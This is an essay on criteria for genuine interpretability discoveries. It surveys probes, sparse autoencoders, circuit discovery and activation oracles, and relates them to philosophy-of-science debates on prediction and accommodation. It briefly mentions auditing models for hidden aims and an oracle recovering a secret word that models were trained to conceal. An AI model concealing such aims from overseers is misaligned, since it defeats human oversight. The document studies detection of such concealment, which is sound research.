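# What should count as a genuine discovery by an interpretability method

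## What interpretability methods claim, and how a finding can be settled in advance

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that takes in numbers encoding a photograph or a passage of text, passes them through a series of layers, and produces an output, such as a label for the photograph or a probability for each possible next word. Each layer computes an intermediate list of numbers, called its *activations*, and researchers call a single entry in that list a unit or neuron. Training adjusts the weights that govern the arithmetic, often billions of them, until the outputs are right on a large body of examples. Nobody writes the resulting procedure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out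 that this is an odd situation for a science, because researchers can inspect every weight and repeat every experiment exactly and still not understand the system.

An *interpretability method* is a procedure that takes a trained network and returns a statement about what the network represents or computes, or why it behaves as it does. Safety auditors want such statements because a model might have learned an aim that does not show in its ordinary answers. Biologists want them because a model trained on biological data might have picked up a pattern that biologists have not noticed. But a method can return a plausible statement that does not describe anything in the network. The content may have come from the inputs the investigator chose, an assumption built into the method, or what the investigator expected to see. Which of these statements should count as discoveries?

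### The main families of method

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two directions of work. An investigator can break the network into parts and ask what each part does, or start from a concept and look for the part that corresponds to it. The families of methods below differ in which direction they take and in what they require at the start.

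An attribution map explains a single output of a network by scoring how much each piece of the input (each pixel, word or table column) contributed to it. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each piece changes. Others delete or alter pieces and measure the effect on the output.

Feature visualisation finds inputs that strongly activate a given unit. The investigator can search an existing collection for the top examples, or synthesise an input by adjusting it until the activation peaks. Someone then has to decide what the inputs have in common.

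A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from activations. It needs inputs already labelled for the property, such as statements marked true or false. It produces an accuracy and, if the classifier is linear, a direction in activation space.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require researchers to specify a concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the standard method in *Position*, which defends SAEs as tools for finding the unexpected. The SAE turns an activation vector x into a longer list z, nearly all zeros, and uses z to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on the size of the entries in z, which drives most of them to zero. Each entry is a *feature*. After training, a language model labels a feature by reading texts on which it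 is high and texts on which it is low, then describing what the high ones share.

Circuit discovery uses a set of prompts on which a network performs a task to identify the subset of components responsible for it. The evidence comes from interventions, such as copying activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and seeing which copies move the answer from Paris towards Rome.

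Activation verbalisers are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are two kinds. The oracle in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) takes activation vectors and a question, and answers in plain text. It was trained on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions and exercises in guessing the text around an activation. In one test, the target models had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that did not contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

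### A fact about the model, the data or the world

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. The classifier takes its input from Pleiades, a model trained on human DNA and its chemical marks. Goodfire traced most of the classifier's performance to nine SAE features, all of which correlated strongly with fragment length. A reader might draw three claims from this. The claim about the model is that the classifier relies on fragment length. The claim about the data is that fragment length helps to separate patients from controls in blood samples from these 81 people. The claim about the world is that Alzheimer's disease changes how DNA breaks up in the blood. This last claim remains a hypothesis, because Goodfire says its analysis cannot distinguish disease biology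 from an artefact of how the samples were collected.

A statement can also be true of the data but false of the model, even when the model is simple enough to write on one line. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They explained its predictions with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here each input's share is the change in the expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the values could become known.

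The result depends on how the unknown values are chosen. The *interventional* version draws them independently of the known ones. For a linear model, the share of input i is then βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Body mass index has no coefficient, so its share is exactly zero. The *observational* version fills in the unknown values from their correlations with the known ones. Learning someone's body mass index shifts their expected waist circumference, which the model does use, so body mass index gets a share of the prediction. It would be wrong to read that share as a fact about the model, which doesn't use body mass index.

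Neither version is a mistake in itself. Chen and colleagues show that a loan applicant who wants to lower a bank model's estimate of their default risk does much better with interventional scores. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000, and the observational scores recovered more of the 40. They call this being true to the data, but a biologist wants such a ranking to reveal the process in the world that produced the data. In the simulation, being true to the data came close to revealing that process because the researchers had written it themselves, but nobody wrote the process behind the Alzheimer's samples. The method in *ExplainerPFN* (2026) is an extreme case, because it scores features from data and predictions alone, with no access to the model, and so can only aim to be true to the data.

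A model can also predict the world very well while working in an entirely different way. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, cite experiments by Vafa and colleagues in which models trained on planetary orbits predicted the trajectories accurately but consistently failed to learn Newtonian mechanics. Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability interprets "the *model*, not the *world*". Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that research conflates auditing a model with learning about the phenomenon it was trained on. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat both as discovery but require independent evidence before a mechanism found in a model becomes a claim about anything outside it. The discussion below concerns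 discoveries about the model, because an interpretability method could in principle establish them by itself and because claims about the world that start from a model depend on them.

### The dog detector

Suppose a network sorts photographs of every kind into a thousand categories. An investigator picks one unit in a middle layer, runs the network on 5,000 animal shelter photographs of dogs, cats and rabbits, and ranks them by how strongly the unit responds. The top fifty are all dogs, so she writes "dog detector" in her notes.

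Suppose the shelter has no pugs, so that every dog in the collection has a long muzzle and no cat or rabbit does. Suppose also that the staff photograph dogs on the lawn and everything else indoors. Then a unit that responds to dogs, a unit that responds to long muzzles and a unit that responds to grass would all put dogs at the top. Write E for the result. Bayes' rule gives

P(dog | E) / P(muzzle | E) = [P(E | dog) / P(E | muzzle)] × [P(dog) / P(muzzle)],

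and since E is equally likely on either hypothesis, the bracketed ratio is 1. The odds after the experiment are the odds before it. If the investigator prefers "dog" to "muzzle", nothing in the 5,000 photographs gave her a reason to. This is one way a finding gets fixed beforehand: the probe dataset, meaning the inputs on which she examined the network, offers no alternative. Horses and empty lawns would have offered one.

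The claim "Among these photographs, this unit responds most to the dogs" is true, and it could have been false, since the unit might have responded most to the cats. But the choice of shelter photographs settled the step from that claim to "dog detector". Much of the argument over interpretability results is about steps of this size, and the wording of a claim often matters more than the measurement. Sharkey and colleagues report a real case, a study of the language model BERT in which annotators read dramatically different meanings into the same directions, depending on which dataset supplied the examples.

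The method can also determine the form of a finding in advance. Sorting photographs by activation produces a top fifty for any unit, and the investigator records one noun per unit, so she was certain to end up with "an X detector" for some X before she ran anything. But no single noun describes some units. Freiesleben and colleagues reproduce an example, unit 55 in a layer of a well-studied image network, which responds to the heads of cats, the bodies of cars, and bees. If the investigator tested this unit on shelter photographs, she would presumably call it a cat detector.

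Every family of methods has a restriction like this. A probe can find only the concept that its labels define. An SAE returns a short list of active directions whether or not the network computes that way. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), an activation oracle answers in a sentence that doesn't show how certain it is, and it often answers when its confidence is low. *LLMs Explain't* (2026), a post-mortem on two methods of explaining language models, attributes much of what the methods appeared to show to structural properties of the models and datasets, such as sparsity and geometric clustering.

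A method has to restrict the answers it can return, and this is not in itself a flaw, just as it is not a flaw that a thermometer returns only temperatures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) even recommends tighter restrictions where too many explanations fit the same evidence. It also recommends that researchers report the restriction, so that readers can treat it as "an assumption rather than a finding". A thermometer reading tells us something new, but we already knew it would be in degrees. Similarly, the label "dog" might tell us something new about a unit, but the idea that the unit detects a single thing was built into the method.

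A label can also reflect the investigator's expectations. A colleague who works on texture may label the same fifty photographs "wiry fur". Both labels fit, but each was chosen to fit photographs already seen, which philosophers call accommodation as opposed to prediction. Sharkey and colleagues warn that people who read top examples project human concepts onto a network that may be using unfamiliar ones. Having a language model write the label replaces the investigator's expectations with the model's. The SAE recipe that Peng and colleagues describe includes a partial check, in which a language model marks a set of texts for the proposed concept and the researcher measures how well the marks agree with the feature's actual values. A label that came only from expectation should do badly. But if the new texts come from the same narrow collection as the old ones, "dog" and "long muzzle" will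 still get the same score.

In *Position*, a paper on the study of training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) ask much the same question about structure found in activations: which of it is surface pattern in the input data, which shows the model's processing, and which is "best ascribed to minds of the people doing the research"? The remedies differ. The horses-and-lawns test helps with the dataset but not with the one-noun notebook, and a second labeller who works blind helps with neither.

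### Four working conditions for a discovery

The conditions below are a proposal, and evidence from actual evaluations may show that some are too strict or too loose. A statement returned by an interpretability method counts as a discovery about a model if:

1. it is true of this model, and could have been false;
2. the probe dataset did not fix it;
3. the method's assumptions did not fix it;
4. cheaper evidence did not already give it.

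"Could have been false" is best read relative to what the investigator knew beforehand, because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function and, in one sense, nothing true of it could have been otherwise. There should be another network that, for all she knew, performs the task equally well, but for which the statement is false. The method should not have returned the statement on that network. If she expected a dog detector and would have written that label whatever photographs came up, nothing the unit did could have counted against it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) repeats a related warning from Leavitt and Morcos against explanations that merely redescribe behaviour and so never risk refutation.

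Requiring an explanation to be true of the model is also demanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate *behavioural* faithfulness, where an explanation yields the same outputs as the network, from *explanatory* faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the network's own. The two differ because procedures can agree on every output and share no steps. Hu and colleagues add that a network may carry information it never uses. A probe that reads "dog" from the activations shows that the information is present, but it takes different evidence to show that anything downstream depends on it.

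The condition about easier-to-obtain evidence is the most open to dispute. The reason for it is clearest with verbalisers. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks the description of the activations seems to add nothing to what the verbaliser could have got from the input text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a mechanism that would make this hard to notice, in which an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from the text alone. Its answer could be correct, and could even be a fact about the model, but anyone who read the prompt would have known it.

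A second route to a known truth is still worth having, and the effort a method takes has no bearing on whether its result is true. But when a laborious method agrees with a simpler one, the agreement supports the method without revealing anything new about the network. A harder problem is that the condition depends on which alternatives people have tried, so a result could stop counting as a discovery when somebody finds an easier way to reach it. The condition is also easier to apply in some cases than in others. Peng and colleagues discuss an evaluation on 113 tasks of detecting a concept named in advance, in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on the model's activations. They argue that SAEs are useful when nobody can name the concept beforehand, and in that case it is much less clear what the simpler alternative would be.

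### Surprise

None of the four conditions requires a finding to be surprising. In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis picked out spots in the salmon's brain as significantly predictive of the emotional scenes. This result was very surprising, but it was false, because the analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from the episode.

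The opposite case, an unsurprising finding that is still a genuine discovery, is less memorable and probably more common. Induction heads are components of language models that help to continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, and finding them in a new model today would surprise no specialist. Yet Biderman and colleagues count them as a success, because researchers have traced their link with learning from context through training and across settings, and have found where it weakens. Similarly, Posner and colleagues report that SAEs trained on protein models recover features that match binding sites and other concepts long familiar to biologists. This teaches biologists nothing new about proteins, but it is still a discovery about the model, which might have predicted well without any such features, much as the orbit models did without Newton's laws.

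## What makes a fact novel: Lakatos, Zahar and Worrall

The investigator chose the label "dog detector" to fit the fifty photographs she had already seen. Suppose she had instead written the label first and then found that the unit's top fifty photographs all showed dogs. Many people feel that the label would then deserve more credit, but the reason isn't obvious, since the unit, the label and the photographs would be the same.

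Philosophers of science have long asked this question about theories. *Accommodation, Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1989) takes its version from Carl Hempel. Balmer constructed a formula to fit the measured wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, and the formula also gave further wavelengths that he did not know about. Hempel asked whether those further wavelengths would have supported the formula just as strongly if Balmer had already known them when he devised it. *Predictivism* is the view that they would have supported it less, because evidence counts for more when a hypothesis predicts it than when someone builds the hypothesis to fit it.

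### From Whewell and Mill to Popper

The dispute grew out of the "method of hypothesis", the practice of postulating unobservable things to explain what people observe. Critics in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries objected that anyone could adjust such a hypothesis until it fitted the observations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell answered that some hypotheses also predict surprising results that nobody has yet observed. He thought a theory could not get such predictions right by chance, so one that did must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that successful predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and that scientific thinkers should not give them much weight.

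Karl Popper came to prediction from a different problem, what makes a theory scientific. He thought that Marx's theory of history and Freudian psychoanalysis were not scientific because their supporters could adjust them afterwards to explain anything. Einstein's theory of relativity, by contrast, made specific predictions that might have turned out false. Popper held that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a *risky* prediction, one where we would have expected a contrary result without the theory. But he rejected induction, so he never held that a successful prediction makes a theory more probable. He gives a reason to prefer theories that make risky predictions, but it is much less clear what reason he can give for relying on the ones whose predictions come true.

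### Lakatos on progress

Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, begins by observing that for centuries people took knowledge to mean proven knowledge. His own standard for science does not require proof. It applies to a *research programme*, a series of theories that share a *hard core* of propositions, which supporters keep throughout. Supporters reconcile the core with the data by adjusting a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses around it. These adjustments produce the series T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, in which a later theory may explain data that its predecessor got wrong.

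The discovery of Neptune shows how this works. Newton's mechanics and his law of gravitation form the hard core, while the number of planets belongs to the belt. Uranus did not follow the orbit that T₁ implied. Adams and Leverrier kept the core and worked backwards from the observed orbit to find what additional planet would explain it. Their T₂ had to fit the orbit of Uranus because they built it from that orbit, but it also implied the existence of a new planet, which astronomers then observed.

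Lakatos calls a programme *theoretically progressive* if each new theory predicts some novel, previously unexpected fact. It is *empirically progressive* to the extent that observations match those predictions. The Newtonian programme was both. If Adams and Leverrier had instead postulated a special force that acts only on Uranus and is exactly strong enough to cancel the error, T₂ would have fitted equally well, but the programme would have made neither theoretical nor empirical progress. By this standard, a programme that isn't theoretically progressive is pseudoscientific, and one programme defeats a rival by making more empirical progress over the long run.

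Much therefore depends on what "novel" means. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, quotes Lakatos as writing that "the only relevant evidence" in assessing a theory is evidence that the theory anticipated. If so, assessing a theory requires knowing which facts count as anticipated. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, report that much of the debate in the 1970s was about this question.

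### Kinds of novelty

A fact is **temporally novel** for a theory if nobody knew it when the theory was proposed. Popper used this sense, and Lakatos did at first. The bending of starlight near the sun was temporally novel for Einstein's general theory of relativity. The slow shift in the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun was not, because astronomers had measured it decades earlier. Yet Newton's theory gave the wrong figure for this shift and Einstein's gave the right one, which looks like excellent evidence for Einstein's theory. A definition that excludes this evidence seems too strict. It also makes the support for a theory depend on whether the fact or the theory happened to come first.

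A simple reading of Bayes' rule has the same consequence. If investigators already know the evidence e, then P(e) = 1 and P(T | e) = P(T), so e cannot raise the probability of any theory T. Some Bayesians reply that we should use the probabilities an investigator would have had if she had not known e but all else had been the same. In *Theory-Confirmation and History*, Worrall (2006) finds it extremely hard to make sense of this counterfactual.

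**Problem-novelty and use-novelty.** In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem that governed the construction of the hypothesis. He gave Mercury as an example because, he said, Einstein did not use its known behaviour to construct his theory. Michael Gardner pointed out in 1982 that Zahar had conflated two ideas. A fact is *problem-novel* if the theorist was not trying to explain it. It is *use-novel* if she did not build the theory to fit it, even if she was trying to explain it. If a physicist sets out to explain Mercury's orbit, but derives her theory from general principles alone and then finds that it gives the right orbit, the orbit is use-novel but not problem-novel for her theory.

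Use-novelty lets old evidence count, but it is harder to establish than when a fact became known. Votsis (2013), in *Objectivity in confirmation*, notes that even the case of Mercury's orbit is disputed, because historians have cited two letters in which Einstein says he used the orbit to choose between versions of his theory. Someone who knows a fact may also tailor a theory to it without realising, so Gardner suggested that we may have to settle for asking what the theorist knew.

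**Novelty relative to the best rival.** Alan Musgrave proposed in 1974 that a fact is novel for a theory if the best available rival does not also imply it. Mercury's orbit is novel for Einstein's theory in this sense, since Newton's theory predicts it incorrectly. The precession of the equinoxes, caused by a slow wobble of the earth's axis, is not novel, since both theories imply it.

Worrall objects that, on Musgrave's view, the precession of the equinoxes supported Newton's theory in 1900 but no longer did by 1914, although neither the theory nor the precession had changed. He thinks Musgrave has confused support with *extra* support. A fact that two theories imply equally naturally supports both, and makes no difference only when we ask which has more support.

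### Three ways to be ad hoc

All these definitions are meant to deny credit to theories patched to fit the facts. Popper called a conjecture *ad hoc* if scientists introduce it to explain a particular difficulty and cannot test it independently. Zahar distinguished three senses of *ad hoc*, only one of which matches Popper's.

A hypothesis is ad hoc₁ if it has no novel consequences compared with its predecessor. Worrall's favourite example is a version of creationism that goes back to Gosse. It holds that God made the world in 4004 BC with pictures in the rocks and buried objects that look like bones. This hypothesis implies the whole fossil record but nothing further that anyone could check.

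A hypothesis is ad hoc₂ if nobody has verified any of its novel consequences, either because the tests failed or because nobody has run them. By this definition, the hypothesis of a planet beyond Uranus was ad hoc₂ until astronomers saw Neptune. Even a good hypothesis is ad hoc₂ until a test succeeds, so the term seems to describe a stage of testing more than a defect.

A hypothesis is ad hoc₃ if it modifies the auxiliary assumptions in a way that goes against the spirit of the programme. A plausible example comes from chemists who believed that burning substances give off phlogiston. When they learned that some substances gain weight as they burn, they proposed that phlogiston has negative weight, which fitted badly with everything else they believed about substances.

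Researchers today seem to understand "ad hoc" in something close to Popper's sense. Schindler surveyed 492 natural and social scientists and 86 philosophers, and all three groups understood ad hoc hypotheses in terms of independent testability and free parameters. Most respondents thought such hypotheses less than ideal, but only a minority rejected them outright. Most natural scientists and philosophers preferred theories with temporally novel successes, but social scientists did not. This is evidence about what researchers value, and they could be wrong to value it.

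### Giere's argument and Howson's urn

The strictest view is that evidence never supports a theory built to fit it. Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that if scientists used the facts to construct a hypothesis, then those facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis", so their fit with it is no evidence that it is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes a counterexample from Howson's *Fitting your theory to the facts* (1990). An urn contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ticket, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats. Suppose that 620 of 1,000 draws are black. The standard estimate of the proportion p of black tickets is then

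p = 0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1000) ≈ 0.62 ± 0.03,

where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. The draws dictated this hypothesis, and the same recipe would have produced a hypothesis that fitted whatever the draws had been. Yet they support it very well. It is hard to think what better evidence anyone could get without opening the urn.

Howson also explains where Giere's argument goes wrong. The observed count of 620 either conflicts with a given hypothesis or it doesn't, and this is not a matter of chance. But the experiment could have given a different count, and a count of 300 would have been strong evidence against p = 0.62.

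The urn refutes Giere's thesis, but Worrall tries to identify what is right about Giere's suspicion. The estimate rests on a model in which the proportion of black tickets stays fixed and every draw has the same chance of being black. The 620 black tickets give no reason to believe that model. If an assistant had been swapping tickets between draws, the recipe would still have returned 0.62 ± 0.03. So the draws support a value of p only for someone who already accepts the model.

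### Worrall's sodium lamp

Worrall develops this thought with an example from nineteenth-century optics. A physicist accepts the general theory T that light consists of waves in a medium. T implies that light from a sodium lamp has some wavelength λ, but it does not specify the value of λ. The wavelength is therefore a *free parameter*, a quantity whose value must be determined from data.

To fix it, the physicist shines the lamp through two narrow slits a distance d apart and looks at the bright and dark fringes on a screen at a distance D. Let X be the distance from the central fringe to the next one on either side. With a couple of idealisations, T implies that X / √(X² + D²) = λ / d, and therefore

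λ = dX / √(X² + D²).

The physicist can measure every quantity on the right-hand side of the equation. Suppose the slits are 0.1 mm apart, the screen is 1 metre away and X is 5.89 mm. Then λ is about 589 nanometres, and she has a more specific theory T′, according to which light consists of waves and sodium light has a wavelength of 589 nanometres.

How much does the measurement e support T′? Given T, e entails T′, and there is no stronger support than that. But if X had been 7 mm, the physicist would have written down 700 nanometres and gone on believing in waves. The measurement gives no reason to accept T in the first place. Worrall calls this *conditional* support. Ignoring measurement error, it makes the two theories stand or fall together:

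P(T′ | e) = P(T | e).

Gosse's creationism has the same logical form. For someone who already believes that God created the world in 4004 BC much as it is now, the fossils are close to conclusive evidence that God included pictures in the rocks, but they give no one a reason to be a creationist in the first place. Unlike the creationist, who has no independent evidence for his general theory, the physicist had good empirical reasons to believe in waves before she measured any fringe, so she can drop the condition and simply believe T′.

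*Unconditional* support extends to the general theory as well, and a result can provide it in two ways. One is by following from a theory whose parameters other data have already fixed. With λ set at 589 nanometres, T′ implies that sodium light passing through a single slit 0.05 mm wide will produce its first dark band about 11.8 mm from the centre of a screen 1 metre away. If the band appears there, it supports both T′ and the general theory that light consists of waves, because the physicist had no parameter left to adjust.

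Worrall finds the same pattern in a more important episode. Fresnel and Arago discovered that the two-slit fringes vanish when the light from the two slits is oppositely polarised. This result more or less forced wave theorists to conclude that the waves vibrate across the direction of travel, but it gave sceptics of the wave theory no reason to change their minds. They got one when Hamilton worked out what the revised theory implied about certain crystals and Lloyd confirmed it by experiment.

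The other way is for a result to follow naturally from the core itself. Mars usually moves eastward against the stars, but sometimes it stops, goes backwards for a while and then resumes. Ptolemy's astronomy puts the earth at the centre and explains this by having Mars move on a small circle, an epicycle, whose size and speed astronomers chose to match what they saw. On Copernicus's theory the earth moves too, and Mars seems to go backwards whenever the earth overtakes it. Astronomers had known about the backward motion for centuries, so it was not temporally novel for Copernicus. According to Worrall, it nevertheless supports Copernicus's core idea but not Ptolemy's. This holds only for the general pattern, since Copernicus needed epicycles of his own to get the numbers right.

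The core implies the backward motion only if we add that the earth moves faster than Mars on a smaller orbit, an assumption that Worrall calls natural. Votsis complains that Worrall says very little about what makes an assumption natural. This seems to be the weakest part of the account, because supporters of a theory tend to find its assumptions natural. The route through fixed parameters is easier to apply, since anyone can check whether the one-slit data went into the calculation of λ.

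Worrall thinks unconditional support should persuade us because it would be a kind of miracle if a theory had such successes and were completely wrong. He concludes only that the theory is probably "along the right lines", and he admits that this is not much of a justification.

### Does it matter what the theorist was thinking?

Jarrett Leplin objected to use-novelty on the grounds that a theorist's hopes, expectations, knowledge and intentions do not seem to have the right connection to how good her theory is. Musgrave had made a similar point by imagining two scientists who reach the same theory, one using e and the other not. It would be absurd to say that e supports the theory when one of them proposes it but not when the other does.

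Worrall replies that we can judge whether evidence supports a theory without knowing how the scientist arrived at it. Support is a logical relation between the evidence, the specific theory and the general theory behind it. It depends on whether the evidence was needed to get from the general theory to the specific one, not on when anyone learned the evidence. The wave theory doesn't determine the wavelength of sodium light, so the fringes were needed to find it. If a physicist correctly guessed 589 nanometres without using the fringes, they would still give the wave theory no unconditional support, because nothing in the theory led to her number. If a theory does fix the value of a parameter, but a scientist fails to notice and measures it instead, the measurement supports the general theory even though he used it to construct the specific one.

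Schindler argues that Worrall has put forward two incompatible accounts. One depends on whether scientists used e to construct the theory, and the other on whether the theory has a free parameter that e could fix. Schindler thinks the first account restores the special status of temporal novelty, because nobody can build a theory around evidence that nobody has, whereas it is often hard to find out whether a scientist used evidence that was available. This seems right as practical advice. If an outsider can't reconstruct how a theory was built, the fact that the result came later is good evidence that nobody fitted the theory to it. But the date matters only as evidence about whether the theory was fitted to the result, and a good record of the theory's construction would serve as well.

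Votsis raises a different objection, which is that the two-slit and one-slit measurements can each fix λ. A physicist who starts with two slits will say that, of the two results, only the one-slit result gives unconditional support, while a colleague who starts with one slit will say the reverse. They have the same theory and data but disagree because of an accident of history, and Worrall wanted to avoid that kind of dependence on history.

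Worrall anticipated a case like this and answered that the two physicists agree on how much support the theory has in total. Each used one result to set the parameter and has one left to support the theory. A theory fitted to both results would have none left to support it, and a theory that implied both without any fitting would have two. Votsis regards this as burying one's head in the sand. Worrall's answer seems reasonable if the question is how well the evidence as a whole supports the wave theory, but it leaves us unable to say what each result contributes by itself.

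Historians have also studied what persuaded scientists in practice, and they have argued most over Mendeleev's periodic table. Mendeleev arranged the 62 known elements by atomic weight and predicted new ones to fill the gaps. Chemists later discovered three of them, gallium, scandium and germanium. Stephen Brush searched the chemical literature of the time and concluded that a predicted element counted for more than a known element that fitted the table, although he ranked the fit with known elements as the chief reason for accepting the periodic law. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, reply that his own figures undermine his conclusion. Of 244 textbooks from 1871 to 1890, 76 mention the periodic law, and 33 of those do not mention the successful predictions. The Royal Society awarded its 1882 Davy Medal jointly to Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, who had predicted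 no new elements, and the citation mentions none. Many of Mendeleev's predictions also failed, including two elements lighter than hydrogen. However, 43 of the 76 textbooks did mention the successful predictions, and leaving them out is rather weak evidence about what convinced a textbook's author. Scerri has since denied that he and Worrall were arguing in favour of predictivism, and Pulkkinen, in *The Value of Completeness*, argues instead that accommodating known facts was a precondition for Mendeleev's predictions. Douglas and Magnus conclude that it remains unclear what persuaded the chemists.

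### Core, parameter and data in an interpretability claim

Worrall's account applies to the statement "this unit is a dog detector". The core is the assumption that the unit detects some single thing that we have a word for. The free parameter is the noun, which the investigator used the fifty photographs to fix. If we accept the core, the photographs support "dog" over "cat", but they do not support the core itself, because the investigator would have written down a noun for any unit.

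Her position is worse than the physicist's. Each possible fringe spacing corresponds to exactly one wavelength, so the measurement determines λ for anyone who accepts the wave theory. The shelter photographs leave "long muzzle" and "grass" open as possibilities, so they don't determine the noun even for someone who accepts the core.

Once she has settled on "dog", the label implies that, among photographs she did not use, the unit should respond to a pug on a sofa but not to a horse or an empty lawn. Success would support both the label and the core idea that the unit detects one thing. The core idea also has a consequence that can be tested before anyone proposes a label. In any large and varied collection, the photographs that activate the unit most should have something in common. Unit 55, which responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees, fails that test.

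Other methods divide up in a similar way. The claims in this table are invented, but they are of a common type.

| Claim | Core | Free parameter | Data that fix it | A result that would support the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe finds a "truth direction" | One direction separates true statements from false ones in general | The direction | Statements labelled true or false | The same direction works on unrelated subjects |
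| An SAE feature stands for legal language | The network computes with a small number of active features | The feature's direction and its label | The activations used in training and the texts shown to the labeller | Raising the feature makes the output more legalistic |
| Twenty components recall capital cities | A small part of the network does the task | Which components | The prompts used in the search | The same components do the task in prompts with different wording |

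This record-keeping is easier in one respect than it was for Einstein or Mendeleev, because a method runs on a computer and researchers can record exactly which inputs went into a result. But people also make choices that no log contains. If an investigator tries several layers and reports the one with the clearest features, the choice of layer is also a free parameter that the investigator has used the data to set.

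Use-novelty alone does not ensure that new data can separate a theory from its rivals. Another 5,000 photographs from the same shelter would be use-novel for "dog", and temporally novel too if the staff took them last week, but like the first 5,000 they could not separate "dog" from its rivals. Mario Alai's notion of *functional novelty*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it, comes closer to what she needs. Alai requires that a theorist could have reached the theory without the new fact, that the fact was improbable beforehand, and that it differs in kind from the data used to construct the theory. The pug and the empty lawn differ in kind from the shelter photographs in exactly the ways that matter for telling "dog" from its rivals.

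Musgrave's version of novelty, which compares a theory with its best rival, is also useful here. The natural rival of an interpretability tool is whatever an investigator could learn without it, so a finding is novel in Musgrave's sense only if the investigator could not have learned it without the tool. This is the earlier condition that easier methods had not already given the result.

That condition seemed to have the odd consequence that a discovery could stop counting as one when somebody found an easier way to make it. Worrall's criticism of Musgrave helps to explain this. When an easier method establishes a statement as well as a harder one did, the evidence for the statement is as good as before, just as the precession of the equinoxes still supported Newton after 1914. The harder method has lost its advantage over the alternatives, an advantage that always depends on what alternatives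 exist at the time.

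## Overfitting, reliable methods and severe tests: why prediction might matter

Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who collects evidence in secret, fits her theory to it, and then publicly predicts the result she already has. Most people would think she has cheated, and Michael Gardner compared such a lie to fabricating results. But if evidence supports a theory equally well whichever came first, her lie about the timing doesn't make the theory seem better supported than it is.

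Worrall's appeal to miracles does little to explain what she did wrong, and other philosophers have looked for a more specific explanation. Most of them defend *weak predictivism*, the view that prediction is a sign of some other feature that makes a theory more credible. *Strong predictivism* holds that prediction is better in itself. If only the weak view is true, someone who could observe the other feature directly would not also need to know whether the theory had predicted the evidence.

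### Curves that fit too well

Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Measurements contain random error, so even a true theory will almost never match them exactly. If a theory matches them more closely than a true theory would, it has been fitted partly to the error.

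They don't think accommodation is always suspect. In one of their examples, Marsha measures her desk, reads 150 centimetres off the tape, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She built this hypothesis from the measurement, and there is nothing wrong with it.

A harder case involves two scientists whom they call Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the data are the lengths of a spring with different weights hanging from it:

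| Weight (hundreds of grams) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (cm) | 12.5 | 13 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 21 | 21.5 |

The best straight line through these points is 10 + 2x, which misses each of them by half a centimetre or a centimetre. A polynomial of degree five goes through all six exactly. For a weight of 700 grams, the line gives a length of 24 centimetres and the polynomial gives minus 18.

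Hitchcock and Sober measure the risk of overfitting with a result that Akaike proved in 1973. Let M be a model, meaning a family of curves with k adjustable parameters, and let L(M) be the curve in the family that makes the data most probable. Then, on certain assumptions, an unbiased estimate of how accurately M will predict new data is

log Pr(data | L(M)) − k.

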